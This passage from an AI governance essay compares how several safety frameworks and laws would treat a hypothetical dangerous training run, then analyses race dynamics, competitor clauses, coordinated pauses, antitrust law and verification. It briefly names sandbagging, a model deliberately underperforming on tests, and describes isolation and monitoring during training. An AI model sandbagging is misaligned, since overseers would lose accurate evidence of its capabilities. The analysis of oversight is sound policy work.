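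The first version of California's SB 1047 would also have applied before day 1, by requiring the developer to decide whether it could rule out a hazardous capability. Foley, a law firm, describes this determination as a "reasonable belief", so a developer that made an honest mistake would not necessarily have broken the law. This developer could hardly have claimed such a belief, because it had no stronger model already known to be safe to compare with its own.

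The developer could still have trained the model if it had adopted the required protections, including security against sophisticated attackers. It lacks that security, so the bill would have barred it from starting the run, even though nobody had predicted what would happen on day 60. With better security, it could have started unless an unreasonable risk remained, and the next required assessment would have come after training.

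If the run had gone ahead illegally, the state attorney general could have asked a court for a fine. At one dollar per 10¹⁸ operations, the run costs $160 million. If that were the whole development cost apart from labour, the maximum fine would have been $16 million for a first violation and $48 million for a later one. The court could have ordered the developer to stop only if there was harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

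### OpenAI's safety case and Amodei's principles

The guidelines in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* do not cover pretraining, so the developer could finish all 80 days without a safety case. It would need its first one before starting reinforcement learning on the pretrained model.

The new ability might not invalidate that case, which has to show that the next stretch of training is unlikely to cause serious harm. A model that can explain how to make a weapon does no harm while it stays contained and nobody misuses it. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and keeps frontier training off the live internet. Isolation also makes it harder to steal the weights remotely, but the company would still have to protect them from its own staff. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025),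 the new ability would be a High capability, which requires safeguards before deployment.

If the sixteenfold increase came from reinforcement learning instead, the training team would need an approved case before day 1. Without one, the company's Control Room system should block the job, but no outside body could punish the company for overriding the system.

Under Amodei's principles, the developer's risk assessment at the start of training would probably reveal the weak security, but nobody would have to approve the assessment. The authorities could block the run if they judged the risk unacceptable or the safeguards too weak for the model's capability. Neither Diario TI's summary nor La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* mentions a fine or a date for the first government test. If that test came only at release, the authorities might learn of the ability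 weeks after day 60, though evaluators inside the company could tell them sooner.

If the model counted as much more capable than the last one, the waiting period would apply whatever the tests found. The developer would finish on day 80 and could not use the model to improve its successor until sometime between day 140 and day 170.

| Rule | Trigger | First check | Burden of proof | Decision-maker | Penalty for carrying on | Provision for rivals |
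|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Warning signs in tests while security is not ready | Day 20 | Training continues unless tests find warning signs | The company | Damage to reputation | Limited competitor clause |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Report dates, a release, or concern about an internal model | Possibly after day 80 | The company explains the remaining risk; nothing to show before the run | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Damage to reputation | Delays depend on rivals, and only at the research threshold |
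| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | 10²⁶ operations, or a dangerous ability | Before day 1 | The developer must win approval for a plan; no standard stated | National authority | Refusal of deployment; liability for harm; no fine listed | National rules harmonised through an international body |
| SB 1047, first version | 10²⁶ operations, or similar expected performance | Before day 1 | The developer rules out the danger or adopts protections | The developer, subject to the courts | Fine of up to 10%, then 30%, of development cost | None stated |
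| OpenAI's training safety case | Start or continuation of reinforcement learning | After day 80 | The training team argues that the next stage is safe | Senior leaders, each with a veto | The company's own system stops the job | None stated |
| Amodei's principles | Start of training; capability thresholds without stated values | Day 1 | The developer assesses the risk; the authorities need grounds to block | Government agency | An order blocking training, use or release; liability for negligence | Same law for all frontier companies; export controls on chips |

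### Timing and enforcement are separate choices

A voluntary rule can require evidence earlier than a binding law does. If the hypothetical developer follows Anthropic's 2023 policy, which is voluntary, the run stops 40 days before the danger appears. California's SB 53 is binding and in force, but its own terms would let the run finish and require the developer to publish a summary of the risk assessment at release.

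The two can also work together, with the company setting the timing and the state enforcing it. If the developer had published the 2023 policy as its framework under SB 53, California could fine it for training past the warning on day 20. But the fine could not exceed $1 million per violation, about 0.6 per cent of the cost of the run. The company could also leave its stricter promises out of the framework. When OpenAI (2026) published its framework for complying with California's law and the European code, it noted that some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements.

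An early check does not guarantee strong enforcement either. The Future of Life Institute's standards require approval before day 1 but list no fine for a company that ignores them. SB 1047 had fines from the start, but a developer willing to pay them could probably have kept training until the danger was imminent. OpenAI has the fastest way to stop a job, but its own managers control it. Amodei would let an agency halt training directly, the strongest power of the six, though the agency would have to know when to use it. thezvi thinks outsiders could at best notice if a company gamed its risk assessment.

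### Evidence before and after the model exists

Before day 1, the developer can test only the old model, and would have to predict the abilities of a model trained with 12 times as much compute. By day 20, the developer can test a partly trained version of the new model, and the full run will use three times the compute used so far. From day 60, the developer can test the finished model for the ability directly, but a thief could also steal that model or an employee could misuse it.

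Stopping also becomes less attractive as the run goes on. On day 1, the developer can save $160 million by giving up the run. By day 60, it has spent $120 million and can finish the model for another $40 million. A later check gives the developer better evidence but also more reason to explain it away.

Late checks therefore depend on good security, and companies may overestimate theirs. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI. Many may have been minor, but with so many found, a developer probably should not assume its weights are safe because nobody has reported a theft. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has also begun to require that its most sensitive models be trained and run on computing clusters with strictly limited access.

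A developer can reduce how much it has to predict by training and testing a smaller model first. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI trained a smaller model while its largest planned run was on hold, to check its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment". In the invented case, the developer could spend $40 million to train a separate model with 4 times the old model's compute and test it thoroughly. The developer would learn much more than from the old model, but would still have to predict the effects of the next threefold increase.

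AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, recommends that developers assess risk repeatedly, from before pretraining until after deployment. Assessments before pretraining must rely on estimates of the model's capabilities. At each step, developers would have to adopt the safeguards for the model's risk tier. AIGI prefers numerical estimates but would have developers work through possible scenarios when the margin of error is unacceptably large. In the invented run, the developer would probably work through scenarios before day 1 and rely more on measurements from day 20. None of the six rules requires both approval before pretraining and tests during it, although Amodei's agency could presumably require both.

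### Where to draw the threshold

The invented run assumes that the ability appears at exactly 12 times the old compute, but real abilities develop by degrees. Suppose that 5 per cent of novices could complete the weapons task with the model's help on day 40, 20 per cent on day 60 and 40 per cent on day 80. With a threshold of 5 per cent, the model would count as dangerous from day 40. With a threshold of 40 per cent, it would count as dangerous only from day 80, when the run ends. A company testing for danger and a regulator demanding proof of safety both have to choose a threshold, and their tests will sometimes be wrong whichever one they choose.

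Compute is easier to measure, but relying on it can put the run under the wrong rule. Suppose the developer gets a factor of four from extra compute and another factor of four from better algorithms. Effective compute still grows 16 times and the dangerous ability still appears, but the run uses only 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Under the Future of Life Institute's standards, the developer would only have to register the run, unless it expected the finished model to be dangerous. SB 1047's clause on expected performance might still have covered the run, but only if someone had correctly predicted the model's performance.

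The Future of Life Institute (2025) later proposed tiers based on a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence, with separate requirements for training and deployment. The lowest tier covers AI that is weak in all three. These qualities are more directly related to danger than the number of operations used in training, but nobody can measure them before a model is trained, so an authority would again have to rely on a forecast.

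Anthropic acknowledged a related problem in 2023, when it compared its task to "building the airplane while flying it". Its higher safety levels were for AI systems that nobody had built, whereas the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist.

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets High and Critical levels only for dangers that meet five criteria, including that the danger must be measurable. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, did not yet qualify, and OpenAI was still working on ways to test for it. A reviewer applying a safety-before-scaling rule could block a run because of possible sandbagging, but would then need other evidence to decide when the developer could proceed.

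## Which design holds up under competition

The developer in the invented run had no rivals, but a real developer would lose part of its lead by stopping. If its rivals continued, the world might be little safer.

The first argument for responsible scaling policies is that they require nothing expensive of a company until a test finds danger, which helps to explain why a dozen companies had written one by early 2026. Such policies may also spread by example, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that such a company also speeds up the whole field.

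Amodei gives no figures, but the frameworks that followed Anthropic's in 2023 and 2024 are some evidence for his view. A company can also influence others by weakening its commitments. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, thezvi expected other companies to become less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

Supporters of safety-before-scaling rules reply that a developer that promises to stop late in the process must do so when it has the most to lose, because by then the model is valuable and the race is close. If a rule binds every developer, cautious ones don't lose customers to less careful rivals. OpenAI used this argument in November for its proposed shared standards, and wrote that its September pause had come at "a real competitive cost". The main objection is that developers the rule doesn't cover, especially foreign ones, gain an advantage.

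Anthropic's reversal supports the point about late promises. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic and advocated the change, also thought that companies know too little in advance to choose binding commitments well and may come to regret them. This objection applies equally to a law that fixes its thresholds early.

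### Two developers at a threshold

Suppose that two equally matched developers, A and B, must each decide whether to hold at a capability threshold or proceed past it. The numbers are invented. If both hold or both proceed, they share the market and earn 6 each. If one proceeds alone, it earns 10 and the other earns 2. A catastrophe would cost each of them 50. It cannot happen if both hold, but it has a 5 per cent chance if one proceeds and a 10 per cent chance if both do. The expected loss for each developer is therefore 2.5 or 5, which leaves these net payoffs:

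| | B holds | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | A 6, B 6 | A −0.5, B 7.5 |
| A proceeds | A 7.5, B −0.5 | A 1, B 1 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by proceeding whatever B does, since 7.5 is more than 6 and 1 is more than −0.5, and the same is true of B. Both therefore proceed and get 1 each, although each would have got 6 if neither had proceeded.

A developer that holds alone gets −0.5 whether its voluntary commitment is a responsible scaling policy or a safety-before-scaling rule. Each developer gains 1.5 by proceeding, whatever the other does, so an expected penalty above 1.5 makes both hold. If the authorities catch only half of all breaches, the fine has to exceed 3.

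Even if California caught every breach of a published framework, its maximum fine of $1 million would deter breaches only if one unit of payoff in the game were worth less than about $670,000. At that value, winning the race alone would bring in less than $7 million, far less than frontier developers earn.

After an incident, the risk of lawsuits, lost customers or a second, worse incident can deter a company from continuing, as a fine would. These risks may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work for weeks in 2026 while their rivals continued. The developers in this game would never stop under those conditions.

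The complaint that late promises are harder to keep than early ones holds in this game only if the extra earnings from going ahead grow faster than the developer's own estimate of the danger. The temptation of 1.5 is the extra 4 that a developer earns by going ahead minus the extra 2.5 that it expects to lose in a catastrophe. Both figures are likely to grow as models improve. The earnings may well grow faster, because the people who estimate the danger also stand to profit.

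Even with an adequate penalty, the choice between the designs matters when tests are unclear, and competition makes unclear tests more likely. Under an RSP, a developer that finds no evidence of danger may continue, so it has a reason not to look hard. A safety-before-scaling rule gives the developer a reason to look for evidence of safety, but also to exaggerate how reassuring that evidence is. An outside examiner has an easier task under the second design, because the developer must make a written argument that the examiner can challenge.

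### When holding alone achieves nothing

Now suppose that one developer proceeding alone creates the full 10 per cent risk, and a second adds nothing. The earnings stay the same.

| | B holds | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | A 6, B 6 | A −3, B 5 |
| A proceeds | A 5, B −3 | A 1, B 1 |

If B proceeds, A gives up 4 by holding back without reducing the danger, which stays at 10 per cent. This is the argument from marginal risk, and Anthropic relied on a version of it when it dropped its unilateral pause.

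But the change also removes the incentive to cheat. If its rival holds, a developer now gets 6 from holding and 5 from proceeding, so a joint halt is stable once each developer expects the other to hold. A should hold if it thinks B is more than 80 per cent likely to do the same. At exactly 80 per cent, holding (0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 3) and proceeding (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1) are both worth 4.2.

The marginal-risk argument for dropping a unilateral pause therefore also supports shared rules with independent checks. A company that believes its own caution is pointless while others race should want a rule that stops everyone, and inspectors who can confirm that everyone has stopped. Amodei has called for such a law, though the draft bill Anthropic wrote in October was much weaker.

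Which of the two games is more realistic depends on the danger. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make weapons, a second such model may add little risk. Theft is different because each company's weights are another target, so a company that declines to build a dangerous model leaves one fewer to steal. Developers who cite marginal risk should therefore have to say which risk they mean.

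### What formal models of races find

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level, from none to complete, and the team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its project succeeds rather than causing a disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity, which is how much each minds a rival's success. At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

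The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster at maximum enmity, if capability varies over twice the range that safety does.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

These results are for an imaginary race and are not forecasts. They illustrate two of the paper's findings, that extra teams and extra knowledge usually make a race more dangerous. A team that learns a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, and the rival does the same. Reducing enmity helps a great deal. With five teams that know nothing, halving it lowers the risk from 60 to 20 per cent.

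If this model is right, companies that publish their progress could make the race worse. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that this depends on the earlier model's assumption that the team with the best score always wins. They let luck play a part by adding a number for decisiveness, which sets how much a small lead matters. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 65 per cent if it is 6, and over 99 per cent if it is 50.

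When states can see each other's capabilities, they may relax if they are far apart or cut corners on safety if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that, unless a small lead is very likely to decide the race, the first effect is stronger and public information is safer than each state knowing only its own position. AI companies a few months apart have so far all kept many customers, which suggests that small leads do not decide the race. Recursive self-improvement could change that if the first company to achieve it pulled away from the rest.

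They also studied races in which the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, and the problem of marginal risk recurs there. The more evenly the two sides share responsibility for safety, the less each invests in it, because a state bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

In both papers, a disaster is never worse than losing to a rival at maximum enmity. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) removed that limit in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and asked when two states would agree to a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, while a state that pauses for safety has none. They measure the harm from losing control relative to the benefit of a safe win, which they set at 1.

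If two equally capable states get nothing from defeat and uncertainty about the technology is fairly low, then by the paper's formulas they race when the harm is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a joint pause and a race are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. If the uncertainty doubles, those limits fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can be confident that a sprint would win.

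When one state is ahead, another possible outcome in the model is that the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. A domestic pause could lead to this outcome.

The paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. That doesn't affect the formulas, but it is a reason for more care with the claim that a stable moratorium may be closer than people assume. Roussel and colleagues support this claim by citing open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government safety institutes, which show that many people are worried but not that a government would give up a lead.

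Other writers disagree about whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models it as one, defining a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Under this definition, a state that pauses alone always becomes less secure. But the definition leaves out catastrophes that harm both sides, so the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer mutual restraint if it could rely on the other. They argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, a race for it also risks a war between great powers and a loss of control, so states that want to survive should cooperate.

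Much of this dispute is about how bad each side thinks a catastrophe would be. In the first invented game, both developers would hold even without a penalty if each lost more than 80 in a catastrophe, instead of 50.

### Clauses that let a developer follow its rivals

Several company policies contain a competitor clause. Until 2026, Anthropic's allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The stated reason, in the passage thezvi quotes, was that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If it did so, the company would have had to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

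OpenAI's clause is stricter, because OpenAI must first confirm that a rival has gone ahead without comparable safeguards. Even then, it must stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind's condition was looser. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the company presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

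If both developers in the game had Anthropic's old clause, each could predict that the other was about to cross the threshold, and both could lower their safeguards before either had done anything wrong. If both had OpenAI's clause, neither could move first, because each would have to confirm that the other had already done so. Both would then keep their safeguards, at least if they were honest about the evidence.

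Even OpenAI's clause fails once there is a third developer with no policy. That developer's conduct could release the other two, which would then only have to stay somewhat more careful than the least careful company in the field. The only real limit left would be the requirement not to increase the overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met it.

Anthropic's 2026 replacement is weaker than either clause because a lack of evidence about rivals usually counts against delaying. thezvi compared the old clause to glass that the company might have to break in an emergency. He wrote that under the new policy, Anthropic was willing to reach dangerous thresholds first unless others had explicitly committed to restraint, even if its own added risk was not small.

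Traders on a prediction market lost confidence in the old promise. In 2023 they gave about a 35 per cent chance that Anthropic would pause for at least a month, but by April 2026 the price was close to zero. Anthropic did delay a pretraining run that November, but it did so voluntarily.

### Pausing together

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed replacing developers' individual promises to pause with a collective one. Under their proposal, an evaluator tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops work on similar models and withholds related research. Other developers are told the result and also stop work on similar models. The developer and outside experts then study the capability and add safeguards. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the test it failed.

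Under this scheme, all companies may keep scaling until a test finds a dangerous capability, as under an RSP. They must then all stop until there is evidence that scaling is safe, as under a safety-before-scaling rule. This also deals with the marginal-risk objection, because the company that reports the danger is not the only one that stops.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a scheme in which AI companies pause work after a model fails a safety test. In the weakest, companies pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they sign a contract with one another that sets financial penalties for a breach. In the third, each company signs an agreement with the same auditor, which runs the tests, tells the others about a failure and decides when work can resume. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pause, and a regulator enforces them. Alaga and Schuett thought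 the shared auditor came closest to being both useful and achievable, and wanted a legal requirement eventually.

They also saw how companies might abuse the scheme. A leading company could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its rivals, and a trailing one could do so to catch up. Developers could keep improving their algorithms on small models during the pause, then make a sudden jump when it ended. A company could also break its contract and pay the penalty if the next model was worth more. These problems do not rule out the scheme, but the auditor would need to see much of what companies did during the pause.

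### Antitrust law

An agreement to pause may also be illegal. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they ordinarily condemn an agreement to limit output without considering its justification. A joint pause has the form of an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

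Safety may not be a defence even if a court weighs the benefits. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people who never bought the product, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

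The four versions of coordinated pausing carry different legal risks. A company that decides by itself to pause has made no agreement, so it faces little legal risk. A contract among rivals carries the greatest risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, though one firm's failed test would still reduce another firm's output. A statute requiring the pause would largely remove the risk, because the firms would be obeying a law rather than an agreement with each other.

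Firm commitments, notices to rivals, inspections and penalties make a voluntary joint pause credible, but they are also the evidence a prosecutor would need to prove an unlawful agreement. An RSP that a company adopts by itself is legally safe but leaves the company at risk of falling behind its competitors. OpenAI's proposal for standards that developers agree among themselves could create the same legal risk as a joint pause, while the federal law that Amodei wants would mostly avoid it.

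American officials could reduce the uncertainty without a new statute. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead would like any new guidance to address safety pauses. He does not want a general exemption for AI companies because they might use it to hide ordinary collusion.

### Checking that a rival has stopped

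In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted several well-resourced companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to confirm that the others had stopped. It added that a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. In the second game, each developer would need enough information to be over 80 per cent confident in the other.

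How hard it is to check that companies are keeping an agreement depends on what they have agreed to stop. A large pretraining run occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks, so the owner of the data centre will probably notice it. Reinforcement learning is harder to spot, because much of the work is running the model, which a company also does for its customers. Improvements to tools and prompts may leave no trace outside the company. An agreement limited to pretraining would be the easiest to check, but it would miss a growing share of progress.

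Alaga and Schuett suggest ways to confirm that a company has released the same model an auditor tested. The auditor can compare the two models' answers to a secret set of questions, or ask the company's computing provider to compare digital fingerprints of their weights. Both methods require the company to have declared the model. To find a hidden one, inspectors would have to rely on records of computing use, whistleblowers and access to staff.

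The two researchers thought in 2023 that only ARC Evals could serve as the shared auditor. By November 2026 ARC Evals, now called METR, had studied Anthropic's internal data and signed an agreement to place assessors at OpenAI. METR is better placed than anyone else outside the two companies to compare them. But neither company has publicly given METR the power to stop the company's work because of something found at the other, and Anthropic redacted much of what METR learned.

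Inspectors could confirm that a company had stopped training its models without revealing how capable those models were. The race models suggest that it is worth keeping capabilities private, because a company can hold back more safely when it knows a rival has stopped, but knowing that a rival is just behind can make holding back harder.

### Rivals outside the rule

A national law can remove the competitive pressure between two American developers to scale before they have safety evidence, but both would still face that pressure from a foreign developer. If the foreign developer scales while they wait, they lose the market to it and are still exposed to the risk from its model.

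While that developer is too far behind to reach the threshold, American companies can hold together without being overtaken, for roughly as long as their lead lasts. Amodei puts that lead at 6 to 12 months at most, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that Chinese models may be only a matter of months behind. Both figures are estimates from men whose companies compete with Chinese developers.

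Pausing for two weeks every quarter would add up to eight weeks a year, which would use up a six-month lead over Chinese developers in a little over three years if they kept to their previous pace. They might slow down too, because followers that learn from the leader's products and published research would have less to learn from.

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought the worry about China was exaggerated. They expected pauses to be short, American export controls to limit the supply of advanced chips, and Chinese companies to hesitate over language models for fear of the Communist Party. The last reason now looks weaker, because in 2025 the chief executive of Alibaba announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

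Policymakers can also make the opposite mistake and race against a rival that is further behind than they think. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the US Air Force, which believed in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The United States hurried to build its own, then discovered in 1961 that it already had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between states, finds that a state that is behind holds back from using a risky technology until it catches up, provided that it is weak or the hostility between the two is only moderate. A leader that paused until it lost its lead might therefore cause the dangerous contest it hoped to prevent. This is a good reason to keep a one-sided pause short, but a weaker reason to race at full speed, because a leader that never slows down gets no safety benefit from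 being ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that faster development leaves researchers less time to study each level of capability before the next arrives.

Racing also makes a later agreement harder to reach. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy and hinders joint work on safety, and that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind seemed worse. *The IAEA Solution* examines a bargain in which the side that is behind agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In some conditions such a pact enforces itself, because each side loses something by leaving. The United States has so far done more to restrict China's access to AI technology than to offer that technology in exchange for restraint.

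Governments can regulate their own companies before they reach an international agreement. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published a plan in which an international agreement came before serious domestic rules. In August 2026, its *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that starting with domestic rules might be better. Those rules would reduce the American lead, but they would also produce inspectors with experience in verifying a halt, whom any agreement with China would need.
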